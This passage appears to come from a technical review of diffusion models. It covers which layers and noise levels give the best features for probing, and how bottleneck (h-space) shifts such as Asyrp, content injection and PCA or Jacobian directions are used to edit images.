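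Features from the middle blocks at late, low-noise steps worked best, while those from early steps were mostly uninformative. Large parts became readable at higher noise than small ones, and the best block was deeper for large parts than for small ones. Grouping the features without labels showed a similar pattern, with block 6 separating coarse regions and block 12 separating fine parts of a face.

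For their full method, Baranchuk and colleagues joined the features of blocks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12 at steps 50, 150 and 250 of 1,000, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel. Ten small networks then predicted each pixel's class by majority vote. The score is the mean intersection over union, given as a percentage. For each class, this divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and labelled areas by the number in at least one of them, and the mean is taken over classes.

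| Pictures (classes) | 10 labelled images | 20 labelled images | Full set | Masked autoencoder, full set | GAN-based method, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms (28) | 38.2 | 46.2 | 49.4 (40 images) | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| Cats (15) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 53.7 (30 images) | 52.4 | 36.5 |
| Horses (21) | 56.9 | 63.8 | 65.0 (30 images) | 63.4 | 45.4 |

The masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, was the strongest competitor. The diffusion features clearly beat it on bedrooms, but on cats the difference is well within the variation between runs. The diffusion features beat the GAN-based method on all three sets, even with only 10 labelled images.

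Two of the study's checks are useful for planning a sweep. Wider or deeper probes changed the scores by at most 0.2 points, so probe size wasn't limiting the results. Drawing new noise for every training pass, instead of reusing one sample, lowered the bedroom score only from 49.3 to 48.9. The draw may matter more at higher noise levels, and averaging over several draws is a precaution that takes little extra compute.

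### Coarse classes, fine classes and plankton

In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram examined whether the best layer depends on how fine the distinction is. They compared layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and several other models by training a classifier with four convolutional layers on each set of features. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. DeepFloyd-IF is a U-Net that works on pixels, and DiT is a diffusion transformer.

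| Model and layer | Accuracy at step 25 | Accuracy at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second decoder stage | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second decoder stage | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

In Stable Diffusion, the choice of layer matters far more than the choice between these two steps. Accuracy drops sharply at the third decoder stage, where Kim and colleagues found features that respond to textures such as grass.

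They also trained sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each feature, they measured the spread of class labels among the ten images that activated it most. A small spread suggests that the feature responds mainly to one class. On Caltech-101, whose classes are easily distinguished objects such as elephants and sailing ships, the spread rose steadily from 9.4 at the bottleneck to 25.6 at the third decoder stage. On pet breeds, it was lowest at the second decoder stage (8.6) and did not exceed 9.9 at any layer.

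The spread is a rough measure because it is the standard deviation of class numbers, which have little to do with resemblance. A mixture of classes 3 and 4 therefore counts as purer than a mixture of classes 3 and 90. The spread also gives a different best layer from classifier accuracy, which on Caltech-101 was still highest at the second decoder stage, though the bottleneck came much closer than it did on pets. So the bottleneck seems to group images cleanly by coarse class, but a trained classifier can extract more class information from the next stages.

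The best noise level also depended on the task. Step 25 worked best for breeds and aircraft models. For Caltech-101, the classifier did better at intermediate steps, and the label spread at the bottleneck was lowest at step 200. A researcher who fixes the noise level before varying the layer can miss the best combination of the two, which is a reason to test every combination.

Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, did this for microscope images of plankton, whose species may differ only by a small spine or a faint internal band. They trained a U-Net from scratch on 70 classes without using the labels. They then fitted a linear probe at 12 decoder locations and nine steps from 1 to 600, and kept the pair with the highest validation accuracy:

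(t*, ℓ*) = the pair (t, ℓ) that maximises validation accuracy

The best setting was step 25 at the third location, the last block at the decoder's coarsest resolution of 16×16. They scored it on the held-out test set only after selecting it, and it reached 92.4%. DINOv3, adapted to the same images without labels, reached 80.3%, and the best network trained end to end on the labels reached 95.1%.

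The third location was also the only one that included self-attention, so the sweep can't separate the effects of depth and attention. The best noise level also depends on training. When Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues gave nearly clean images less weight in the denoiser's training, the features stayed accurate at higher noise levels, whereas with uniform weights their accuracy fell steadily. The best settings from a sweep on one model are therefore only a starting guess for another, even one with the same architecture.

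### Accuracy through the depth of a transformer

A diffusion transformer is a stack of equally wide blocks, with no bottleneck or decoder stages to guide the choice of layer. Each block adds its output to a running representation called the residual stream. In *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (September 2026), Liang, Kou and colleagues fitted linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes after each of the first 11 blocks of 12-block models. They mixed image and noise in fixed proportions, so "25% noise" means 0.75 times the image plus 0.25 times the noise.

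In one model that predicted the clean image, accuracy at 50% noise peaked at 35.1% partway through the stack and fell to 27.5% after block 11. The middle noise level was also best after block 11, where accuracy was 25.3% at 25% noise and 22.8% at 75% noise.

A second model had the same architecture but predicted the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Its best layer reached only 6.8% at 50% noise. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the residual stream, which must carry the noise through every block because the velocity depends on it. Later blocks therefore have to work on noisy representations. When they widened the stream and assigned separate parts of it to small areas of the image, the velocity model's peak rose to 36.2%. This supports their explanation, but the original velocity model also generated very poor images, so its low scores may partly reflect a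 training failure.

A repeat of the test used models that denoise DINOv2 features, the output of a pretrained image encoder, instead of pixels. Probes after block 11 scored 80 to 81% at every noise level. Probing the noisy input directly gave 80.5% at 50% noise, so the denoiser had added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy.

In the same control, which uses no denoiser, accuracy rose from 79.4% on clean features to 80.8% at 75% noise, perhaps because fresh noise in each round of training keeps the probe from overfitting. A rise of about a point with added noise may therefore come from the probe's training rather than the denoiser.

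### Why the peak tends to be in the middle

With almost no noise, the denoiser has to find faint speckles on a nearly complete picture. Local detail is enough for this, and the network can copy much of it from the input. More noise hides the detail, so it helps to recognise that a blurred shape is a cat's ear. With too much noise, the network can't recognise the cat either.

A linear calculation by Liang and colleagues makes part of this precise. Small patches of natural images vary mostly in a few ways: of the 768 independent directions in a 16×16 colour patch, eight account for 90% of the variance. Take a direction along which clean patches have variance λ, and add noise with variance 1 in the ratio r. From their formula, the best linear estimate of the clean patch keeps this share of the signal:

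share kept = λ / (λ + r²)

Suppose a broad shape has λ = 1 and a fine detail has λ = 0.01.

| Noise-to-signal ratio r | Broad shape kept | Fine detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 0.33 (25% noise) | 90% | 8% |
| 1 (50% noise) | 50% | 1% |
| 3 (75% noise) | 10% | 0.1% |

Moderate noise thus removes most of the detail that differs between two pictures of the same class and leaves most of the broad shape. At r = 3, the noise has nine times the variance of even the broad shape. If the class depends mainly on broad shape, accuracy should peak somewhere between no noise and r = 3. For plankton or pet breeds, where small details distinguish the classes, the peak should move towards less noise, as it did. But the formula describes a linear estimate of separate patches, and it doesn't predict which layer will do best.

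For layers, the usual explanation is a compromise. Those near the output must produce a noise estimate for every pixel, which favours local detail, and the bottleneck has too few positions to represent small parts. A July 2026 argument adds that the bottleneck should at least be less noisy. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, consider a downsampling convolution, which replaces each small block of values with a weighted sum. If the noise in those values is independent, with standard deviation σ, and the weights are k_1, k_2 and so on, then the variances add:

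noise after the layer = σ · √(k_1² + k_2² + …)

Averaging a 3×3 block gives each of the nine values a weight of 1/9. This cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Lim and colleagues measured average values of 0.20 and 0.15 for this square root in the two downsampling layers. Repeated downsampling would then leave little independent noise at the bottleneck.

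But small weights also shrink the image signal. Averaging helps only because neighbouring pixels resemble each other while their noise doesn't, so the two SDXL figures alone don't show that the signal-to-noise ratio improves. The derivation also covers only a single linear layer acting on one channel. Lim and colleagues caution that the result "does not directly prove semantic concentration" at the bottleneck. In Kim's pet results, for example, the bottleneck was much worse than the second decoder stage for telling breeds apart.

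Turning the activations back into pictures can also show what a noise level preserves. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, while looking for ways to remove haze from photographs. For each noise level, they trained a decoder to reconstruct clean photographs from the bottleneck activations those photographs produced, then used it to decode the activations of hazy photographs. At low noise, the decoded pictures showed the scene and looked much like their clean counterparts. At higher noise, they mainly showed the haze. Near pure noise, they showed no consistent pattern of either the scene or the haze.

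This fits the idea that broad properties survive more noise, since haze covers the whole image. But each decoder was trained only on clean photographs, so its output for a hazy one could partly reflect biases from its training. Two-dimensional maps of the activations, which didn't rely on the decoders, offer some reassurance. In these maps, hazy and clean versions of the same scene lay together at low noise, while all the hazy images separated from the clean ones at higher noise.

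### Where to start, and how not to choose

These results suggest where to centre a first sweep. The step numbers are out of 1,000 and need converting for models with other noise schedules.

| Property | Layers to try first | Noise to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse class (elephant or ship) | Bottleneck to second decoder stage; middle blocks of a transformer | Moderate, around step 200 |
| Fine class (breed or species) | The decoder's deeper half, after the bottleneck; middle blocks of a transformer | Low, around step 25 |
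| Parts of objects | Several middle decoder blocks joined together, with shallower ones for small parts | Several levels, from step 50 to 250 |
| Texture | Third decoder stage | Low, around step 25 |
| Depth | Middle decoder blocks | A wide range |

The last two rows have the weakest evidence. The evidence for texture is mostly that images activating the same feature looked alike. The suggestion for depth is extrapolated from large objects, because none of these sweeps measured depth and Chen's depth probes were applied to images during generation.

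Whatever the property, picking the best cell of the grid by its test score and then reporting that score as the result tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose all 108 probes in a grid have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 500 images. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 108 scores would average about 84.5%. In practice the probes share test images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, though not zero.

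How much it matters that a layer was chosen on the test images depends on what the score is for. Kim and colleagues compared layers by test accuracy, and the 19-point gap between the bottleneck and the second decoder stage is too large to plausibly be luck. A lead of one or two points over a rival method could be luck if the layer had been chosen on the same images. Baranchuk's team limited the problem by using one set of blocks and steps for every dataset. With too few labelled images for a separate validation set, a researcher can choose the layer and noise level by cross-validation within the training set, then run the chosen probe on the test images once.

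## Editing at the U-Net bottleneck with a text description

Kwon and colleagues built an editing method on h-space called Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. It adds a vector to the bottleneck activations while the denoiser regenerates a photograph, and leaves the diffusion model's weights fixed. The user describes the change in words, such as "smiling face", so the method needs no labelled examples. The team mostly used pixel-space U-Nets that each generate one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs or churches. These models have no text input, so a second model has to relate the description to the image.

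### From a description to a shift

That second model is CLIP, a pair of encoders that give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Asyrp compares changes in these vectors. For a smile, E_T encodes the text and E_I the images:

ΔT = E_T("smiling face") − E_T("face")

ΔI = E_I(edited picture) − E_I(original picture)

L_direction = 1 − (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

This directional loss is 0 when the picture's vector has moved in the same direction as the text's, and 1 when the two changes are perpendicular. An older approach compared the edited picture directly with the target text, which tended to make different pictures turn out similar.

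An edit runs as follows:

1. Use DDIM inversion to find the photograph's starting noise x_T.
2. Start the sampler from x_T. At each editing step, let the U-Net compute its bottleneck activations h_t, and let a small extra network f_t turn them into a shift Δh_t.
3. Compute two noise estimates, ε from the original activations h_t and ε̃ from h_t + Δh_t.
4. Use the shifted estimate for the clean image and the original one for the direction term:

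x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(ε̃) + D_t(ε)

Only f_t needs training. At every editing step, the training code compares the edited clean-image estimate with the one from an unedited run and updates f_t to reduce

L = λ_CLIP · L_direction + λ_recon · |P_edit − P_source|

The second term discourages unnecessary changes. For most face edits, λ_CLIP was 0.8 and λ_recon was three times the CLIP similarity between the two descriptions. "Face" and "smiling face" have a similarity of 0.899, which gives a λ_recon of 2.7. "Human" and "painting in the style of Pixar" have a similarity of 0.667, which gives a λ_recon of 2.0 and allows larger changes to the picture.

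The extra network, f_t, has two layers and applies the same weights at each of the 64 bottleneck positions. Kwon's team also tried optimising a separate Δh_t for every step, but this took longer and required careful tuning of the learning rate. Each new description needs its own f_t, and training one on 1,000 images with 40 steps each took about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards.

### Is the asymmetry necessary?

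Kwon and colleagues changed only P_t because of a theorem in their paper, according to which a shift in both P_t and D_t nearly cancels out. The algebra is short enough to check. Adding Δε to the noise estimate changes P_t by −√(1 − α_t) / √α_t · Δε, which the sampler multiplies by √α_{t−1}. With σ_t = 0, the same shift changes D_t by √(1 − α_{t−1}) · Δε. Together they move the next noisy image by c_t · Δε, where

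c_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) − √(α_{t−1}(1 − α_t) / α_t)

In the first section's example, with α_t = 0.25 and α_{t−1} = 0.36, a noise estimate of −0.9 moved the pixel to −0.34. If a shift changes the estimate to −1.0, the pixel moves to −0.32 when both terms use the new estimate, and to −0.24 when only P_t does.

Real steps are usually smaller. On a common linear schedule, which *CASL* (2026) used when re-implementing Asyrp as a baseline, the noise variance added per step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Near t = 500, the multipliers of Δε are:

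| Steps in the full run | Shift in both terms | Shift in P_t only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.0053 | −0.965 |
| 50 | −0.109 | −1.06 |

So more than 99% of the shift cancels in one step of the long run, and about 90% in one step of the short run. But this doesn't mean that the finished picture stays the same. Collecting the terms of an ordinary DDIM step gives

x_{t−1} = √(α_{t−1} / α_t) · x_t + c_t · ε_θ(x_t, t)

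The same c_t multiplies the denoiser's entire noise estimate, yet the denoiser still shapes the picture because its many small contributions add up. A repeated shift can build up in the same way, even when c_t is small.

To see by how much, divide the equation by √α_{t−1} and write r_t for the noise-to-signal ratio at step t:

x_{t−1} / √α_{t−1} = x_t / √α_t + (r_{t−1} − r_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

If every step from t = 500 down to 0 receives the same Δε, the intermediate ratios cancel and the total change in the finished picture is −r_500 · Δε, or about −3.4 Δε, on both a 1,000-step schedule and a 50-step one. If only P_t receives the shift, each step contributes −r_t · Δε, which adds up to about −590 Δε on the 1,000-step schedule and −31 Δε on the 50-step one. These sums leave out how the altered picture changes the denoiser's later predictions, which could weaken or strengthen the edit.

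The calculation explains why Asyrp rescales its shifts. The total effect of a P_t-only shift grows with the number of steps. Kwon's team trained f_t with 40 steps but usually generated pictures with 1,000, so they multiplied each shift by 40/1,000 to keep the edit equally strong.

It also agrees with what Haas and colleagues found when they put the shift into both terms. Asyrp amplified their edits, but they got very similar results without Asyrp by rescaling the shift. They compared the two by eye on a few faces, using directions found by other methods. Their version needs one pass through the U-Net per step instead of Asyrp's two.

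Kwon's experimental evidence for cancellation was an image that looked almost unchanged after random noise was added to both terms. Denoisers are good at removing random noise, so this is weak evidence that a consistent push towards a smile would also cancel. The asymmetry is therefore better understood as a way to strengthen edits than as a requirement for editing. It is reasonable to try the symmetric version first, since it takes less compute, and increase the scale if the edit is too weak.

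### When to edit, and when to add noise

In Asyrp, Kwon's team applies the shift only during the early steps, because these settle the broad content of a picture while the late ones settle its fine detail. They then let the sampler run normally and finally add random noise to improve the texture.

They set the boundaries with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, based on the features of a trained network. It is 0 for identical images. Editing continues until the clean-image estimate P_t from an unedited run comes within 0.33 of the original photograph. By then it already shows nearly all of the photograph's visual attributes. Larger changes get more steps, because the threshold falls as the descriptions become less alike:

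threshold = 0.33 − 0.33 · (1 − CLIP similarity of the two descriptions)

| Edit to a face | CLIP similarity | LPIPS threshold | Editing runs from step 1,000 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.899 | 0.30 | 513 |
| Pixar style | 0.667 | 0.22 | 446 |
| Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 0.15 | 321 |

The noise phase begins when the LPIPS distance between the photograph and the noisy image x_t has fallen to 1.2, which happened at step 167 for faces and step 293 for churches. Turning a church into a factory required editing down to step 301, which left only eight steps of plain denoising before the noise phase.

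The last phase uses the older, random sampler's value for σ_t instead of zero. This removes a slight graininess that DDIM produces even in unedited pictures. However, repeated runs no longer give exactly the same image, and starting the phase too early changes the content.

Both thresholds are empirical. Kwon and colleagues found that 0.33 worked across their five datasets, and showed that stopping the edit too early leaves the attribute weak while continuing too long damages the picture. Anyone using a different model should treat these values as starting points and try several nearby settings.

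### Does one shift work on every picture?

An editing direction is most useful if it transfers to new images. To test whether theirs did, Kwon's team optimised Δh_t for a smile on a single face and added it to other faces, which also smiled. When they optimised a shift to the noise estimate instead, it distorted the other faces. Averaging the bottleneck shifts from 20 faces gave nearly the same edits as computing a shift for each face separately.

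The shifts were also roughly linear. Multiplying the smile shift by a larger number strengthened the smile, and multiplying it by a negative number reduced the smile, although training did not include negative values. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" together changed both attributes.

To test robustness, the team replaced the smile shift with a random vector of the same length. The faces stayed realistic and changed only slightly, so the smile depends on the shift's direction, not just its size. Chen's study of object layout lacked this random-direction control. At three times the length, random shifts produced varied but still realistic changes. This robustness has a limit, since Haas and colleagues saw pictures deteriorate rapidly along random directions as they increased the scale.

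To test whether the shifts were consistent across steps, the team averaged them over the editing phase and added that average at every step. Edits within the model's usual domain looked almost the same as those made with a separate shift for each step, apart from occasional differences in hair and other details, but edits towards unfamiliar styles differed more. The shift for each step also moved further from the average as denoising progressed, which may be why a single vector works less well for edits that need a long editing phase.

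Nearly all of this evidence consists of example pictures, mostly of aligned faces. Results were less consistent for a model trained on ImageNet, which covers 1,000 very different classes. A single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange needed different shifts, so the team had to gather similar pictures before training f_t. How well a shift transfers probably depends on how alike the pictures are.

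The results also depended on the layer at which f_t was trained. Training it at each of the first six U-Net layers hardly changed the image. The layers immediately before and after the bottleneck could produce the edit but were hard to tune, and later layers caused severe artefacts. So a layer can be a poor place to edit even if concepts are easy to read from it, as pet breeds were from the second decoder stage.

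### Comparing Asyrp with retraining the model

The main competing method at the time was DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each new attribute. Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare the two methods on 40 sets of images. The table gives the share of choices that favoured Asyrp.

| Pictures | Better quality | More natural attribute | Better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
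| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Churches | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

Asyrp's largest margin over DiffusionCLIP, on "smiling" and "sad", is the least certain. No official DiffusionCLIP models existed for those attributes, so Kwon's team trained its own. Asyrp won by less in the other two rows, which use official models.

The team also calculated two automatic scores. Directional CLIP similarity is 1 − L_direction, so higher is better. Segmentation consistency measures how well the regions in the edited picture match those in the original. For smiles, Asyrp scored 0.921 for similarity and 89.0% for consistency, against 0.813 and 91.4% for DiffusionCLIP. For Pixar faces, Asyrp's consistency fell to 76.5%, while DiffusionCLIP's was 89.9%. Kwon's team attributes this gap to the shape changes a cartoon face needs, whereas DiffusionCLIP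 mostly alters colour and texture. That explanation is plausible, but the score can't distinguish wanted shape changes from unwanted ones.

An independent reproduction from 2023, *asyrp extension*, recreated the edits and the linear response to scaling, but not the CLIP scores. Its scores were higher than the originals for smiling (0.955 compared with 0.921) and Neanderthal (0.913 compared with 0.805), but lower for tanned faces (0.933 compared with 0.991). All five were still higher than the scores Kwon's team had reported for DiffusionCLIP, so Asyrp's ranking above DiffusionCLIP seems more reliable than the exact numbers. Asyrp also trains on the same quantity that this score measures, so training can raise the score even where a person would see no improvement.

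The reproduction also replaced the convolutions in f_t with transformer blocks. It measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar feature statistics. The FID fell from 125.8 to 83.7 for Pixar edits but only from 89.2 to 84.3 for smiles. The simple design of f_t, which Kwon's team had not explored much, may therefore have limited the harder edits.

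### Putting one picture's content into another

Asyrp mostly changes the main object and seldom alters the overall style or the object's surroundings. This is useful when the background should stay the same, as in *FLUID* (2025), which shifts the bottleneck activations to change the apparent identity of a face in a photograph. But Asyrp's limited effect doesn't establish how much of a picture the bottleneck controls.

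In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) inverted two photographs, then regenerated the first while replacing its bottleneck activations with those of the second. The resulting image showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted.

The distortion seems to come from a mismatch with the skip connections, which still carried features of the first photograph. Within a single picture, the length of the bottleneck vector and the length of the matching skip-connection vector are correlated, at about 0.3 or more and most strongly near pure noise. Between different pictures the correlation is close to zero. Jeong and colleagues therefore rescaled the new activations h_c to the length of the old ones h, then blended the two:

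h_new = Slerp(h, h_c · ‖h‖ / ‖h_c‖, γ)

Slerp, or spherical interpolation, rotates h towards the second vector by a fraction γ of the angle between them, without changing its length. On 5,000 pairs of faces, the team compared Slerp with plain addition and with Lerp, a straight-line average that isn't rescaled to keep h's length. Identity similarity, computed with a face-recognition network, measures how closely the result resembles the second person. Gram loss measures how much the style differs from that of the first picture.

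| Blend | FID (lower is better) | Identity similarity (higher is better) | Gram loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49.9 | 0.358 | 0.042 |
| Lerp | 36.9 | 0.404 | 0.032 |
| Slerp | 32.1 | 0.439 | 0.031 |

According to the supplement to *Training-free Content Injection* (2024), a straight-line average followed by rescaling gives results much like Slerp's, so preserving the length matters more than the exact path. The team used γ = 0.3. Raising γ above 0.6 lowered the quality without making the face look more like the second person. The blending accumulates over the steps, and the team roughly approximates the first picture's share after n steps as (1 − γ)^n, which is about 3% after ten steps at γ = 0.3.

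A further correction, latent calibration, adjusts the noisy image x_t to restore colours and make-up from the first picture. Strengthening it preserves more of the first picture's style but less of the second person's identity.

Fifty people then judged which photograph each feature of the blended faces came from. The second photograph had supplied the bottleneck activations, and people attributed the glasses to it 94% of the time, but the nose only 72% and the eyes 56%. They attributed hair and skin colour to the first photograph about 95% of the time. The bottleneck therefore strongly influences shape and expression in these face models, but colour mostly comes from elsewhere.

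The method cannot select a small area precisely because the bottleneck grid is too coarse. It produced meaningless pictures when given content from outside the model's training domain. On Stable Diffusion, it separated content from colour less distinctly. With classifier-free guidance on that model, changing only the empty-prompt pass gave poor results, while changing the prompted pass or both passes worked about equally well.

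Later attempts at direct injection have had only moderate success. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) blends bottleneck activations from retrieved reference images into a new picture. Without training, this modestly improved how well pictures matched their prompts, and the team then trained an adapter to do the blending. In style transfer, *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) cites evidence that content collapses under naive bottleneck injection, and builds instead on a method that substitutes keys and values in self-attention.

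### Learning an artist's style at the bottleneck

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, from August 2026, focuses on overall style, which Asyrp rarely changed. Like Asyrp, it trains a small network to predict Δh_t, but it uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and learns from 500 to 1,800 paintings by one artist instead of a text description. Every painting has the same prompt, "A painting". The training code adds noise to a painting and adjusts the small network so that the U-Net predicts the noise better when Δh_t is applied. Since the prompt never varies and the U-Net's weights are fixed, the shift has to capture what the paintings have in common.

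To repaint a photograph, the method finds the photograph's starting noise by DDIM inversion and adds the shift, multiplied by 1 to 1.5, during generation. Separate guidance based on CLIP's image features helps preserve the scene. The table compares the results for the Van Gogh style with those of two common alternatives. Textual Inversion learns a new word vector for the style, and Custom Diffusion retrains the cross-attention layers.

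| Measure for Van Gogh | Bottleneck shift | Textual Inversion | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID to the real paintings (lower is better) | 9.46 | 7.67 | 9.49 |
| Structural distance from the photograph (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.167 | 0.121 |
| Diversity (0.335 for the real paintings) | 0.297 | 0.220 | 0.289 |
| Share of pictures outside the range of the real paintings | 98.8% | 55.0% | 93.3% |

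Textual Inversion had a lower FID and a smaller structural distance than the bottleneck shift for all three artists tested, so these results don't support the team's claim of better stylistic fidelity and content preservation than existing methods. The bottleneck shift produced the most diverse pictures. For Chagall, however, its diversity of 0.311 exceeded the 0.293 of the real paintings, and Custom Diffusion's 0.289 was closer.

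The team interprets the last row as evidence that the method doesn't copy existing works. A picture that looks nothing like a Van Gogh would also fall outside the range of his paintings, so this measure needs to be read together with one for style.

The final result depends on the separate content guidance as well as the bottleneck shift. Without that guidance, the FID for Van Gogh rose from 9.46 to 11.05 and the scenes deteriorated. In one failure, the method applied the style of Nicholas Roerich, who mainly painted mountains, to a photograph of a field with trees and produced mountain-like shapes. The shift had learned the artist's usual subject along with his style. Nothing in the training separates the two, so a researcher who wants only the style needs paintings with varied subjects.

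### Recognising a bad edit

No single score detects every failure, and the scores can conflict. Background preservation is perfect when an edit changes nothing, and agreement with the text may be highest when an edit replaces the whole picture. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) therefore measures layout, background preservation and agreement with the text separately. It compares backgrounds using only the pixels outside the region that should change.

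| Sign of trouble | Useful measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The requested attribute barely changes | Directional CLIP similarity, or a classifier that played no part in training | CLIP scores favour methods that train on CLIP |
| The person is no longer recognisable | Similarity from a face-recognition network | A large change of age or style should lower it |
| The background changes | Pixel error or LPIPS outside the edited region | Needs an accurate mask, and rewards doing nothing |
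| Objects move or change shape | Segmentation consistency, or distance between DINO features | Penalises changes of shape that the edit requires |
| Grain, smears or other artefacts appear | FID over many pictures, and human ratings | FID can't judge a single picture |
| Different inputs give similar outputs | Average distance between the CLIP vectors of the results | Random or broken pictures can also be diverse |

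*Conditioning Matters* also warns that raw CLIP similarity may miss problems with the picture as a whole, because the prompts in its benchmark are short and mostly describe the foreground.

If an edited photograph has a fault, a researcher should first regenerate the photograph without the shift. A fault that remains comes from the inversion or the sampler. If the fault disappears, the researcher can try a smaller scale. If that weakens the intended attribute but a second attribute still changes with it, the direction itself is probably entangled, and adjusting the scale or the phases won't fix it.

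## Finding edit directions from samples and labels

Asyrp relies on CLIP and a text description to find its shifts. Researchers can also find bottleneck directions without a text-guided loss, by studying how the activations vary, how the denoiser responds to small changes in them, or how they differ between labelled groups of pictures. Haas and colleagues tried all three on a pixel-space model of faces. Their directions are fixed vectors v_t, so an edit needs no extra network:

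edited h_t = h_t + γ · v_t

The number γ sets the strength of the edit. Swapping the bottleneck activations of two face images exchanged the people but not the backgrounds, so such directions are more promising for changing faces than backgrounds.

### Directions in which samples vary most

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Haas's team applied it as follows:

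1. Generate many pictures from random noise, and save the bottleneck activations at every step.
2. At each step, compute the principal components of the saved activations.
3. Join the first components from all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on.
4. Add each direction to new pictures at several strengths, and look at what changes.

Generating the pictures and storing the activations take the most resources. For 1,000 pictures and 50 denoising steps, the activations take up about 6.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Haas's team used a version of PCA that processes the samples in batches, so they didn't all have to fit in memory at once. Anyone repeating the third step should check that the components match, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and two components can swap places from one denoising step to the next.

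Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. As in Kwon's test, random directions of the same length changed the pictures only slightly. Apart from the smile, all the recognisable changes affected the whole face or head. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, the components also changed the pictures, but in ways that were harder to interpret. The face model's task is easier because its training photographs are aligned, with eyes and mouths in roughly the same places.

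### Directions to which the denoiser is most sensitive

A direction in which activations vary a lot isn't necessarily one to which the picture is sensitive. To measure sensitivity, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each value of the noise estimate changes when each activation changes slightly:

J_t = ∂ε_θ(x_t, h_t) / ∂h_t = U Σ Vᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition. The columns of V are orthogonal directions in the bottleneck, and the singular values in Σ give the size of each direction's effect. With x_t held fixed, the clean-image estimate P_t depends only on the noise estimate, so the directions that most change the noise estimate also most change P_t.

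For this face model, J_t has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns. That is 6.4 billion numbers, or about 26 gigabytes, for one picture at one step. Power iteration finds the leading directions without storing the matrix:

1. Start with a random direction v.
2. Compute J_t v, the change in the noise estimate for a tiny move along v.
3. Use backpropagation to compute J_tᵀ(J_t v), which is again a direction in the bottleneck.
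4. Scale the result to length 1, and repeat from step 2.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular vector by the square of that vector's singular value. If v starts with equal parts of two singular vectors whose singular values are 3 and 1, the first part is 729 times as large as the second after three rounds. To find several directions, the software updates several vectors at once and keeps them at right angles to each other.

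The resulting edits, such as closing the eyes, opening the mouth or raising the eyebrows, were much more local than those from PCA. Haas's team computed each direction from one face at one step, then applied it at every step. The same directions had similar effects on other faces. Each step gives a different set of directions, so taking three from each of 50 steps leaves 150 to inspect. The evidence is again example pictures. The results were less interpretable for churches and bedrooms.

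*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) takes the Jacobian with respect to the noisy image instead of the bottleneck. *ELROND* (2026) applies PCA or a sparse autoencoder to gradients.

Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing*, tried to estimate sensitivity from the network's weights alone, with no sample pictures. They combined the query, key and value matrices of a self-attention layer in the encoder:

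C = W_Qᵀ W_Q + W_Kᵀ W_K + W_Vᵀ W_V

They then used the eigenvectors of C as editing directions. They reported an editing time of 3 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for the next fastest method and 475 for Asyrp. Their derivation is shaky, however, because they assume that the features are uncorrelated at the edited steps and replace W_V W_Vᵀ with W_Vᵀ W_V without explanation, although the two products generally have different eigenvectors. The speed is plausible, since calculating eigenvectors takes little compute, but the derivation doesn't establish that these directions should be meaningful.

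### Keeping an edit inside one region

To target a region such as the mouth, Haas's team set the noise estimate to zero outside a mask before computing the Jacobian. This finds the directions that change the region most, but doesn't limit how much they change the rest of the image.

Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, tried to separate local changes from global ones. They divide one picture into regions, compute a Jacobian for each region i, and split it into two parts:

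J⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ C⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾

The joint parts C⁽ⁱ⁾ all use the same set of bottleneck directions, which tend to change the whole picture. Each individual part A⁽ⁱ⁾ uses only directions at right angles to that set, and these produce the local edits. To keep the calculation manageable, the team first reduces each Jacobian to its 50 strongest directions, then allows 30 joint directions and five individual ones per region.

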